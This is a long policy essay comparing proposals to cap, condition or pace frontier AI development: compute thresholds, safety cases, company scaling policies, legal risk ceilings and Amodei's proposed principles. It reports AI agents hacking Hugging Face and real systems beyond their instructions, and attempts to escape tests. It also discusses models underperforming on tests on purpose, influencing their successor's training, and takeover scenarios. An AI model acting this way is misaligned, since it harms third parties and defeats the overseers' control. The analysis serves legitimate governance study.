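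The treaty permits systems between 10^21 and 10^24 FLOP but relies on rules about safety methods in this range, requiring both developers and users to show that they follow appropriate safeguards. Miotti gives outside audits, information security and predictions of dangerous capabilities as examples, but leaves each country to write the rules.

Miotti deals with better algorithms by lowering the thresholds over time instead of restricting research, so the signatories have to keep pace with algorithmic progress. Under the threefold yearly trend, a limit set in 2023 would need to fall about ninefold by 2025 to keep the permitted capability the same, yet Scher and colleagues chose the same figure of 10^24 two years later. Miotti's treaty also leaves much of its enforcement system to be set up later. Countries report their own large stocks of chips, prepare and test plans for halting a dangerous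 training run, and promise to negotiate in good faith over an agency to enforce the rules. The agency could lift the moratorium if it had compelling evidence that it could build such systems safely.

Miotti expected some countries to act before others. *Taking control* (2023), a companion proposal, proposes that the United States and Britain start by capping compute at home. The first country to do so would then draft a treaty for the rest.

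Since 2023, developers have trained many models above Miotti's figure of 10^24 FLOP, and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale that the treaty is meant to prevent. A supporter can reply that the absence of a catastrophe does not show that the risk was low. Still, it is some evidence that a limit of 10^24 FLOP in 2023 would have banned many models that were safe, at least in the short run.

Aguirre argues that governments must prevent a runaway to superintelligence but can manage powerful general AI. To prevent the runaway, he proposes two hard caps. No AI output may use more than 10^27 FLOP in total, and no system may run faster than 10^20 FLOP per second, roughly the full speed of 100,000 H100s. The second cap matters because developers can also get more out of a model by letting it reason for longer or by running many copies together.

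These caps are loose. The cap on total compute is a thousand times MIRI's and would have permitted most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026. Aguirre concedes that a compute cap is unlikely to stop AGI powerful enough to disrupt society unless the cap is "quite low".

For such systems Aguirre relies on liability and licensing. The greatest danger, in this view, comes from systems that are highly autonomous, highly general and highly capable all at once. Their makers would face strict liability, with executives personally and even criminally liable in some cases, and courts could order a halt to dangerous work. A company can escape the harshest rules by leaving one of the three properties out:

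- A self-driving car is autonomous, but it does only one thing.
- A personal assistant can be general and autonomous if its abilities are modest.
- A highly capable general system can answer questions without being able to act on its own.

Aguirre wants companies to build these tools instead of AGI. Regulators would later add tiered licenses, with requirements ranging from simple notification to quantitative guarantees of safety and controllability before development begins.

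Aguirre's plan therefore forbids the least and relies the most on judgment. Officials and courts must decide how autonomous is too autonomous, and whether a company's safety case is good enough. This would be a weakness if they faced the problem MIRI describes, that nobody can tell from the outside what a model is capable of. A user can also easily make a passive system active by connecting it to software that carries out its suggestions. However, governments would have to do much less under Aguirre's plan. Aguirre also endorses a stricter plan, *A Narrow Path*, which would send all frontier development through a single international body, but thinks it would take more political will.

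These designs differ in how permanent their bans are. Aguirre's revised text allows that people may eventually choose to build AGI if they can control it, although Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reads Aguirre as saying that people should never develop some levels of capability. MIRI and Miotti intend their bans to end, on conditions that their drafts only outline.

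### Whether a ban leaves room for safety research

Some people who share MIRI's fears think that its agreement would hold back the research it is meant to make time for. They think alignment researchers need not only time but also compute, funding, talented colleagues and, above all, capable models, both to study and to use as research assistants. A method that works on a weak model may fail on a strong one, and researchers may not find out until they try it on a strong one.

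These critics would let developers build the most capable systems that people can still reliably control, and use them for alignment research. They also doubt that an agreement between rival powers would last for decades. If it collapsed after eight years, its value would depend on how much researchers had learned by then.

Scher and colleagues reply that this plan depends on a narrow range of AI systems that may not exist, ones capable enough to make real progress on alignment but still safe to use. Early AGI might not be good enough to solve the problem quickly, and a more capable system would be more dangerous. Users would also have to be confident either that the system was already aligned or that they could get honest work from it if it was not. Scher and colleagues find both unlikely. They accept that the plan might work if companies were far more careful than they are now, but call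 relying on it "an irresponsible gamble".

Their draft leaves some room for safety research. Researchers could keep studying every existing model, including those far above the training limit, and could retrain them with up to 10^23 FLOP. The list of restricted research does not include interpretability or model testing. The technical body could also authorize larger training runs, even above 10^24 FLOP, for purposes such as safety evaluations.

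These exceptions protect the study of existing models better than the invention of new training methods. Above 10^22 FLOP, developers may use only techniques on the approved list, and a new safety training method would not be on it yet. Officials would have to judge whether the method also made models more capable. It often would, since developers train models to behave well and to be useful in the same stage. The United States or China could then veto adding the method to the list, or veto a larger safety experiment, for reasons unrelated to safety.

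If the restrictions halved researchers' yearly chance of finding a sufficient method from 8% to 4%, the total risk with a ten-year cap would be about 10% instead of 7%, using the invented numbers from the previous section. That is still lower than the 15% under a mandate alone, but the cap would lose more than a third of its benefit. A looser agreement that kept the chance at 8% would be better if the more capable models it allowed added less than about 3 percentage points of risk.

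Whether the extra danger would stay below that depends on how well people can control systems somewhat more capable than today's. MIRI thinks that nobody can know this in advance, and that building the systems to find out is the risk its agreement is meant to prevent.

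## The case for allowing development only with evidence of safety

A fixed ceiling on capability depends on a guess about where danger begins, and governments must later agree on when to raise it. Conditional permission sets no fixed ceiling and requires no particular alignment method, but a developer must show that each step is safe enough before taking it.

At least one leading developer now wants a similar requirement for the whole industry. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), they want safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

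### How a standard of evidence limits capability

In the worked example, superintelligence carried a 15% risk of catastrophe with the best known methods and a 1% risk with a sufficient method. Suppose a law lets developers build it only if they can show that the risk is below 2%. Nobody can show that with known methods, so for now the law has the same effect as a ban. Once researchers find a sufficient method, a developer that uses it can meet the standard, and the ban ends without a new law or treaty. If researchers have an 8% chance of success each year, the average wait is 12.5 years, with a 19% chance of waiting more than 20.

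The same law would also suit someone who thinks known alignment methods are enough. If those methods bring the risk below 2%, developers can demonstrate this and continue. People who disagree about how hard alignment is could therefore support the same law, provided they agree on how much risk to accept and what counts as evidence.

Developers would present their evidence in a safety case, a format that *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to development as well as deployment. Covering development matters for superintelligence because a dangerous model could do harm inside the company that trained it, before anyone decided whether to release it.

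A developer has to prove different things as its models improve. In the industry-wide recommendations of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic would at first accept a fairly simple safety case for a model that might conceivably sabotage its developer's work, based mainly on the model's inability to do serious damage. Once that case is no longer believable, the developer would need to restrict and monitor the model and produce evidence that it has no tendency to deceive people.

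An unchanged standard lets weak models through easily and becomes harder to meet as the knowledge gap grows. It also doesn't go out of date the way a compute threshold does. Regulators would still need a trigger, probably training compute, to decide who has to submit a safety case.

### Company scaling policies

AI companies applied this idea to themselves before any government tried it. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), published in September 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each level required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in other companies' policies too.

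In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor. The current policy, in force since July, gives a similar reason: if one developer paused while others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic now separates what it will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations still amount to conditional permission, since a developer should make a "strong argument" that its models will not lead to catastrophe. But Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. It commits to delaying its own work in two situations, both involving models that could replace its entire research staff or that double the pace of AI progress:

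- If Anthropic has a clear lead, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses the lead.
- If every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for safety, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases other than a close race with at least one careless competitor. But a pause would hurt the company most in such a race.

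OpenAI's approach has a similar exception. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks dangerous capabilities in three areas. A model with "High" capability needs safeguards before deployment, and one with "Critical" capability also needs them during development, according to The Decoder. An internal group advises on whether the safeguards are sufficient, and management decides. But if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says "we may adjust our requirements" (Fortune, 2025).

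Under Google DeepMind's 2025 framework, internal bodies such as the AGI Safety Council review and approve a response plan when a model reaches an alert threshold. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Google DeepMind and Anthropic have suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators.

In the summer of 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training. OpenAI acted after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and after early evidence that its upcoming model Astra might have Critical hacking ability. OpenAI disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August while staff gathered more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. On September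 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the model's Critical rating, the company's first.

Anthropic paused some of its work after Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during security tests. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed the pause on August 31, when most of the work had already resumed, and newspapers covered it in September. The company had stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and switched off its riskier reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which a model practices) for several weeks. Meanwhile, staff built a monitor that blocks attempts to escape from a test and alerts a person. Some environments stayed off until someone could review them by hand or a better monitor was ready.

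These pauses show that a company will sometimes give up speed for safety even in a race. They are weaker evidence that scaling policies work. OpenAI's pause was partly a response to a threshold in its own framework, but Anthropic did not cite its scaling policy as a reason. Both companies acted after something had gone wrong, and each decided for itself what to stop and what evidence would justify restarting. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, who wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of ad hoc decisions.

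OpenAI has since moved closer to a standing rule. In September 2026, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. 卜's article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the procedure. Someone from another team looks for flaws in the safety case and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can veto the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, training stops automatically.

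### A legal ceiling on risk

In all these arrangements, the people who judge the evidence work for the company that wants to proceed. AI Futures Project proposed in August 2026 that the US government replace them with outside assessors. It considers this the best of its four options for regulating the pace of AI, but also the hardest to carry out. The other three control how companies use their computing power and their models.

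The government would appoint several assessors and give them the same access to a company that its employees have. Each would estimate the existential risk from the company's operations over a coming period, and a weighted average of the estimates would have to stay below a legal maximum. The assessors must estimate the risk in advance because nobody can learn from an irreversible catastrophe after it happens.

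AI Futures Project gives example estimates, which it stresses are uncertain. If AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating all coding to beating top human experts at almost everything, the project puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover in that time at 75%. Regulation based on safety cases might cut this to about 40%, or roughly 1% a month for each of three companies, without letting China get ahead.

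The arithmetic is right. Three companies over 18 months make 54 company-months, and 1 − 0.99^54 is about 42%. By the same method, the 75% figure implies about 2.5% per company per month, so the ceiling would cut the monthly risk by a little more than half.

However, the calculation assumes development still takes 18 months, and the policy is partly meant to slow it down. AI Futures Project thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. If American companies took that extra year, and each ran at the 1% monthly limit for 30 months, the total risk would be about 60%. Keeping the total near 40% would require a limit under 0.6% a month. Regulators could avoid this problem by instead limiting each company's total risk over the whole transition, which companies would use up as they advanced.

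AI Futures Project calls its ceiling "enormously high" and contrasts it with aviation, where US regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure condition per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread evenly over a month is about 14,000 times that rate, and the outcome would be far worse than a plane crash. AI Futures Project set the ceiling this high because of what it thinks the United States could achieve by acting alone. It would lower the ceiling if China regulated too, and raise it if China sped up.

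Even a weak ceiling on risk might change what companies do. Unlike a limit on computing power, it would give a company close to the ceiling a reason to use a safer algorithm that needs ten times the computation, or to withdraw a model caught trying to influence the training of its successor. Companies would also need plans for events such as a training run producing a more capable model than expected, because assessors would count the lack of a plan as a risk.

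### The conditional AI safety treaty

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit, wants a similar international system. In a 2025 paper, it proposed a treaty with a compute threshold, above which developers would face audits of their models, information security and governance. An international network of government AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The treaty would ideally cover military as well as civilian AI, and it could work only if both the United States and China joined.

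One argument for making such a system international is that a safety case covers only one developer's system. The Existential Risk Observatory points out that many alignment projects seem to assume that aligned AI will protect people from unaligned AI, and that researchers have done little to check whether defense would have the advantage. If it would not, a less careful company could still put people in danger even if the leading company had a perfect safety case.

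The paper mentions the US goal for nuclear reactors, less than one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of operation, as an example of a numerical safety target. The AI Futures ceiling comes to about 11% per company per year, more than a thousand times as high. A damaged reactor core is also a much smaller disaster than an AI takeover.

The treaty is weaker than drug approval in one respect. If the institutes have to find that a risk is unacceptable before they can stop a project, development continues while they are unsure. A drug regulator that is unsure can withhold approval. The difference would matter most for superintelligence, where assessors are likely to be unsure most of the time.

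### What evidence should lift a limit

A government that already has a compute cap could also use evidence of safety to decide when to raise it. Finke calls an event that raises the cap a relaxation condition, and one that permanently ends the agreement a termination condition.

Existing treaties offer little guidance on when restrictions should end. Finke surveyed eight cases, covering nuclear and biological weapons, missile defense, warships, climate change and the ozone layer, and found that none set a condition for ending the treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They mostly set out how a country can leave early. Under START, the 1991 treaty on nuclear arsenals, either side could leave with six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. In 2002, the United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had a similar clause. North Korea announced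 its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty the following year, and many countries still do not accept that it was entitled to leave.

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria, in descending order of importance:

1. Accuracy: the condition tracks whether the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game it.
2. Sovereignty: countries can leave if they change their minds about the risks.
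3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether the condition holds.
4. Precedent: something similar has worked before.

The order depends on an assumption that governments take AI as seriously as they took nuclear war in the 1960s. Less worried governments would care more about sovereignty and precedent. Finke's ratings of the main options are as follows:

| Condition for raising the limit | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
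|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed period has passed | Low | Medium | High | High |
| A country withdraws, citing extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A single global AI project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A new body sets the conditions later | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

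Scher and colleagues would wait for an established consensus that alignment methods for superintelligence work. This is the most accurate condition, but also the hardest to write down. Governments could ask a council of experts to decide when that consensus exists, but they might not accept the council's answer. They could instead require particular achievements, such as mathematical proof that a system obeys its safety requirements, or a complete account of the concepts a model uses to produce its output. Finke doesn't choose between these, and doesn't think any of them would be enough alone.

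In one test of resistance to misuse, testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from an AI system, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five days. A government that had raised its limit after the first result would have acted too early.

A record without incidents is even less informative, since safe use of restricted systems provides little evidence about unrestricted ones. Anyone who wanted to keep the limit could also stage an incident.

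Finke suggests starting with a five-year agreement and using that time to decide on the conditions. A new organization would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption, and the member countries would have to agree to them. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances, a country could leave with four months' notice. Finke chose four months because that is the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data center, so members would have time to respond if a country outside the agreement started building one.

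Finke's plan is realistic about what governments might sign, but after five years it puts the burden of proof on those who want to keep the limit. The limit lapses then unless the members agree on new conditions or an extension, whereas pure conditional permission keeps it in place until someone produces evidence of safety. If alignment proved hard and experts were still arguing about it, a single government that wanted to resume development could let the agreement expire.

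### Whether assessors could do the job

If nobody understands superintelligence well enough to make it safe, assessors may not understand it well enough to estimate the risk either. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration and accepts that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. Anthropic admits that its threshold for automated research has been hard to define, and it revised the threshold again in July 2026. It also warns that AI systems might come to do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment and be able to manipulate the evidence. AI Futures Project notes that METR, which already assesses risks at several companies, does not yet quantify them.

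Supporters can reply that assessors don't need a precise estimate to say no. If the developer has the burden of proof, uncertainty is a reason to refuse approval. The danger is that assessors will approve a safety case that only looks convincing, and the worked example gives an idea of how rare such mistakes would have to be. Suppose that in each year that researchers fail to find a sufficient method, there is some chance that assessors wrongly let a developer build a superintelligence with known methods. Suppose also that nobody breaks the law and that developers build as soon as they have approval.

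| Yearly chance of wrongful approval | Chance that it happens before researchers find a sufficient method | Total risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 2.4% |
| 5% | 37% | 6.1% |
| 10% | 53% | 8.5% |
| 20% | 70% | 10.8% |

A ten-year cap followed by a mandate for known methods gave a risk of about 7%. Conditional permission carries a lower risk as long as the chance of wrongful approval stays below about 7% a year. Even quite unreliable assessors would improve on a mandate alone, which gave a risk of 15%, because they would still delay development and give researchers a chance to find an alignment method that is enough.

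Repeated applications would use up that margin quickly. If three companies each submitted a safety case every year, and assessors had an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving each one, the chance of at least one wrong approval a year would be 14% and the total risk nearly 10%. Regulators should therefore limit how often a company can resubmit, and treat each approval as a precedent that other companies will copy. A dissenting report like OpenAI's could also help, if its author worked for someone other than the company applying.

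Companies would also pressure the assessors. AI Futures Project expects this and doubts that an institution could easily resist it. The pressure is greatest when the assessors are employees. According to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026), the Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks from its models, although OpenAI says the team still exists. In November the company began a trial with four outside organizations, including METR and Apollo Research. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets rules for them on cooling-off periods and disclosing conflicts of interest. These rules are useful, but OpenAI can still decide whether to act on what the assessors find.

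Legal powers would remove that weakness, but a government could pressure assessors to punish a company it disliked or spare one it favored. AI Futures Project points out that bias in a judgment about risk would be hard to prove. A limit on computing power is cruder, but it applies to every company in the same way and makes corruption easier to detect. Using several assessors and publishing their reasoning would help, though companies would want to keep some of the evidence secret.

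A standard that considers only risk leaves out the benefits people lose through delay. Aviation regulators can demand a one-in-a-billion failure rate because manufacturers know how to achieve it, and people can fly in the meantime. Developers of superintelligence might never meet the same standard, in which case lawmakers would in effect have chosen a permanent ban without debating one. Lawmakers could instead decide how much risk to accept by weighing it against the expected benefits. Anthropic makes this kind of comparison in its risk reports, where it explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify the dangers. But a company that profits from the benefits and bears only a small part of the risk is badly placed to make that comparison for everyone else, which is a reason for lawmakers to set the acceptable level of risk themselves.

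## The case for slowing development without stopping it

A law that demands evidence of safety can hold a company back for years if the evidence never comes. Supporters of pacing mostly want development to continue, but slowly enough for researchers and governments to deal with each level of capability before companies reach the next.

Amodei and AI Futures Project both think extra time is more useful at some capability levels than at others. Amodei compares studying the alignment risks of 2023's models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because those models were not capable of much deception, cheating or hacking. Researchers can now observe these behaviors in today's more capable models and test remedies. AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late in the automation of AI research, when haste is most dangerous and AI systems can help most with alignment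 and governance.

In the worked example, superintelligence carried a 15% risk with known methods and a 1% risk with a sufficient one. Suppose a year of research has a 2% chance of producing a sufficient method if researchers have only weak models, and a 25% chance if they have models just short of the dangerous level. An extra year of research then lowers the risk to 14.7% with the weak models and to 11.5% with the strong ones.

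But strong models are also riskier. In this example, the extra year with them does more harm than good if that year itself carries more than about a 4% chance of catastrophe. The case for pacing therefore assumes that some AI systems are capable enough to speed up alignment research and still controllable, which MIRI doubts.

Without rules, companies would probably spend the least time at the capability levels where extra time is most useful. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. If each generation of models shortens the work of building the next, the last steps before superintelligence could take months or even weeks. A capability ceiling alone doesn't solve this, because companies could race up to it and then race again as soon as governments raised it.

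### What the employees asked for

AI companies were already discussing a coordinated slowdown in June 2026. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reported that OpenAI had proposed an international organization that could slow frontier development when necessary, so that safety work and society could keep up. In July, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Sam Altman said on a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

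The employees' letter, "Pacing the Frontier", followed on July 28. Its signatories warn that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They say society might need to buy time, but competition discourages any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

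The signatories do not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to "don't want a pause" but want the option of slowing down later. They also don't say which tools they have in mind. The blogger thezvi defends this vagueness in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* because it let people sign without agreeing on how large the risks are or when to act.

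akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list of signatories on the day of publication. It had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. By August 2, Willison (2026) gave the total as 1,324. One count that thezvi quotes put the signatories at about 10% of Anthropic's staff, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, so the letter does not show what most employees think. But the signatories include many senior people, such as the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and several of Anthropic's founders.

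OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies. OpenAI wrote that the world may at some point need to pace AI progress, and offered to help develop ways to do so. The most notable company not to endorse the letter was SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI.

### Three rules the US government could impose

AI Futures Project responded a week later with its four options for domestic regulation. Unlike the ceiling on risk, the first three don't require anyone to estimate the chance of a catastrophe.

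The simplest option is a temporary stop to training. Companies would have to use all their computing power to run finished models for outside customers, and any capacity they couldn't sell would stand idle. AI Futures Project thinks the government could impose this rule almost immediately and enforce it fairly easily. Companies could still stockpile data for future training and find more efficient ways to run existing models. The stop would gain time only at the capability level companies had already reached, and AI Futures Project sees it as a stopgap until the government is ready to let training resume under other rules.

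The second option sets minimum shares of computing power for certain uses. A company might have to use at least 70% of its computing power to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research whose results it publishes, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. The company would keep most of its revenue, but its capabilities research would slow down.

Auditors with extensive access to the company would check the 70% figure. A company could try to get around it by paying a customer to generate training data and send it back, or by training on records of what customers did. AI Futures Project would ban both practices, and thinks interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to catch cheating if the penalties were harsh.

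The 25% safety share is harder to police because the same research often makes models both safer and more capable. AI Futures Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results. A company that used this share to improve its models would then be funding work that also helped its competitors. But a company might keep its best models and algorithms out of its safety experiments to avoid revealing them, making the research less useful. The proposal allows some exceptions for secrets such as a model's architecture, and researchers can ask the auditors for more. AI Futures Project would start with a safety share of about 5%, low enough that little harm would result if companies used all of it to improve capabilities. It would raise the share once the publication rules worked.

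Regulators would adjust the shares based on how fast capabilities were rising, as measured by a combined score across many tests. Companies might train their models to do badly on those tests. Auditors could check for this by training a model further on the tested tasks to see whether its performance jumps, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance.

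Under the third option, companies could use a model for AI research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Auditors would look at what newer models were doing and decide whether it counted as AI research. AI Futures Project would like to exempt safety research, testing and monitoring, but a company might disguise other work as one of these. A stricter version would allow AI-assisted safety research only within a published safety share. Regulators could lengthen or shorten the nine months, or limit the models used for research by capability instead of age.

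Under this option, models would also reach the public before they worked on their own successors, giving outsiders a chance to find problems first. The option would also delay the point at which a misaligned model had both the ability and the opportunity to sabotage the next model's training.

AI Futures Project expects minimum shares to cause most of their delay at fairly low levels of capability, and an age limit to slow progress more at high levels. The table uses invented numbers to show why. It assumes that minimum shares make all development take three times as long and that the age limit prevents any new generation of models from arriving less than nine months after the last.

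| Model generation | Months at full speed | Months with minimum shares | Months with a nine-month age limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 36 | 12 |
| Second | 6 | 18 | 9 |
| Third | 3 | 9 | 9 |
| Fourth | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Total | 22 | 66 | 39 |

The difference matters because AI Futures Project thinks the United States could delay for only about a year before China caught up. If the government loosened the shares until they added 12 months in total, more than six of those months would go to the first generation and only about two weeks to the fourth. An age limit of a little over seven months would also add a year, but more than six months of it would go to the fourth generation. If the last steps are the most dangerous, the age limit is a much better use of a limited delay.

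An age limit also does little to slow development if AI research does not accelerate. In the table, it adds nothing to the first generation. People who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself could therefore accept the limit as a precaution, whereas minimum shares would slow companies down even if the doubters were right.

AI Futures Project recommends either minimum shares or an age limit, after a temporary stop if necessary. It is confident that aggressive pacing should start by the time AI has fully automated software engineering, which the team's median estimates place between 2027 and 2030. Its members disagree about whether to start aggressive pacing now, but all favor immediately trying something milder, such as a published safety share of 5% to 20%. A government that waited for full automation might change its mind in the meantime, or recognize the milestone only after companies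 had passed it.

### Plan A

AI Futures Project also proposes a far more ambitious plan in *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026. The United States and China would agree to delay superintelligence until about 2040, and each would verify that the other is complying. AI Futures Project thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades, compared with the year or so available to the United States alone.

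Under the plan, companies publish all their AI research, including research on capabilities. This makes it easier for each country to check the other, lets more people join the debate about safety, and gives companies less reason to look for better algorithms. The AI Futures Project doesn't recommend that the United States do this alone, because American companies would be giving away their secrets. To verify the deal, the countries could refit data centers so their chips can run existing models but not train new ones. They would need to prepare the equipment in advance, because without it they might have to switch off most of their AI chips at first.

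A long delay creates its own danger. While the agreement lasted, both countries could accumulate chips that they weren't using to improve AI. If the agreement then collapsed, developers could use them all at once and pass through the dangerous levels faster than if nobody had slowed down. To prevent this, Plan A proposes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which both sides would lose their chips if that happened. That should deter either side from leaving, but it also gives each a strong reason to check how secure its own chips are before signing.

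Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors on Plan A have published guesses about how likely the world is to follow it or one of several less cautious courses. Kokotajlo revised his odds after the employees' letter and, according to thezvi, became substantially more optimistic that people would choose wisely. He stresses that the numbers are only guesses, and his co-authors' numbers differ somewhat. AI Futures Project's example of domestic regulation without a deal like Plan A still left about a 40% chance of an AI takeover.

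The plan has the two countries reach their deal before the United States regulates much at home. AI Futures Project now suggests the reverse order may be better. Domestic rules need only one government's approval, and experience enforcing them would help in negotiating and running an international system. China might also adopt similar rules for its own safety.

### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's proposals are closer to what a US legislature might pass. In the September essay, he gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was speeding up AI research, and in the Hugging Face break-in, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

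The essay proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, which Anthropic promised to do whether or not its competitors did. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress. Governments would help, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Finally, democracies would seek agreements with authoritarian governments to the extent that they could verify them.

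Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours. Jensen Huang, who runs the chip maker Nvidia, dissented, and Washington then called the idea a hoax, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reported that neither President Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act.

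In the November essay, Amodei outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier, based on five principles. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes them as follows:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models, and the government can block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
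3. Outside evaluators work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee.
4. A "speed limit" prevents full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement.
5. Further rules moderate how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry.

The speed limit could be a waiting period before a company may use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted 14 days, and Parekh adds that the company may still use a new model for safety and security work during that period.

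Requiring each new model to wait before it helps build the next one limits how many times a year AI can improve its successor. A 90-day wait allows about four such steps a year, a 60-day wait about six, and a 14-day wait up to 26. AI Futures Project's nine-month rule would allow four steps in three years. None of these rules limits the size of a step. A company might also avoid the wait by releasing a series of small improvements, each too minor to count as "significantly" more capable, so regulators would have to compare each new model with the last one that completed its wait.

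The fifth principle is meant to cover the rest. Parekh describes it as a set of capability thresholds that a company may not cross without matching gains in safety and security. It would add these conditions to the pacing.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI's benefits are large, and that people can build it safely. The law would therefore come with strict controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and better protection against the theft of American models.

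Anthropic has also slowed some of its own work. It postponed pretraining of its next models, planned for November, by at least six weeks so that staff could improve security and alignment. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company has also held back the general release of new frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse, and is moving more than 100 people to safety and security work. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

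The political prospects are uncertain. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for AI legislation. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto it.

### Whether pacing is too weak

People who think developers lack a sufficient alignment method can object that slowing development only delays the disaster. Once a waiting period ends, a company is allowed to continue even if researchers have learned nothing.

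Nate Soares of MIRI made a similar complaint about the employees' letter, in remarks quoted by thezvi. He welcomed the request and the frank warning about automated research, but thought the signatories played down the danger. He argued that officials would close a bridge at once if experts disagreed about whether its chance of collapsing was small or very large. The letter mentions using the extra time for security measures and stronger oversight, but Soares doubted that either would contain a self-improving superintelligence. He wanted the signatories to ask for the option to stop before automated research got out of control.

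How much slowing development helps depends largely on how much progress researchers make on alignment in the extra time. Amodei believes that another year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. With the invented figures, two more years at an 8% yearly chance of success would lower the risk only from 15% to about 13%. Halving it in two years would require a yearly chance of about 32%, four times as high. That might be realistic if today's models are as informative as Amodei says and can do much of the research. It is much less plausible if success depends mainly on an idea that nobody has had yet. A wait of 60 to 90 days achieves little unless it applies to many generations in a row, or unless evaluators can use it to stop a model they find dangerous.

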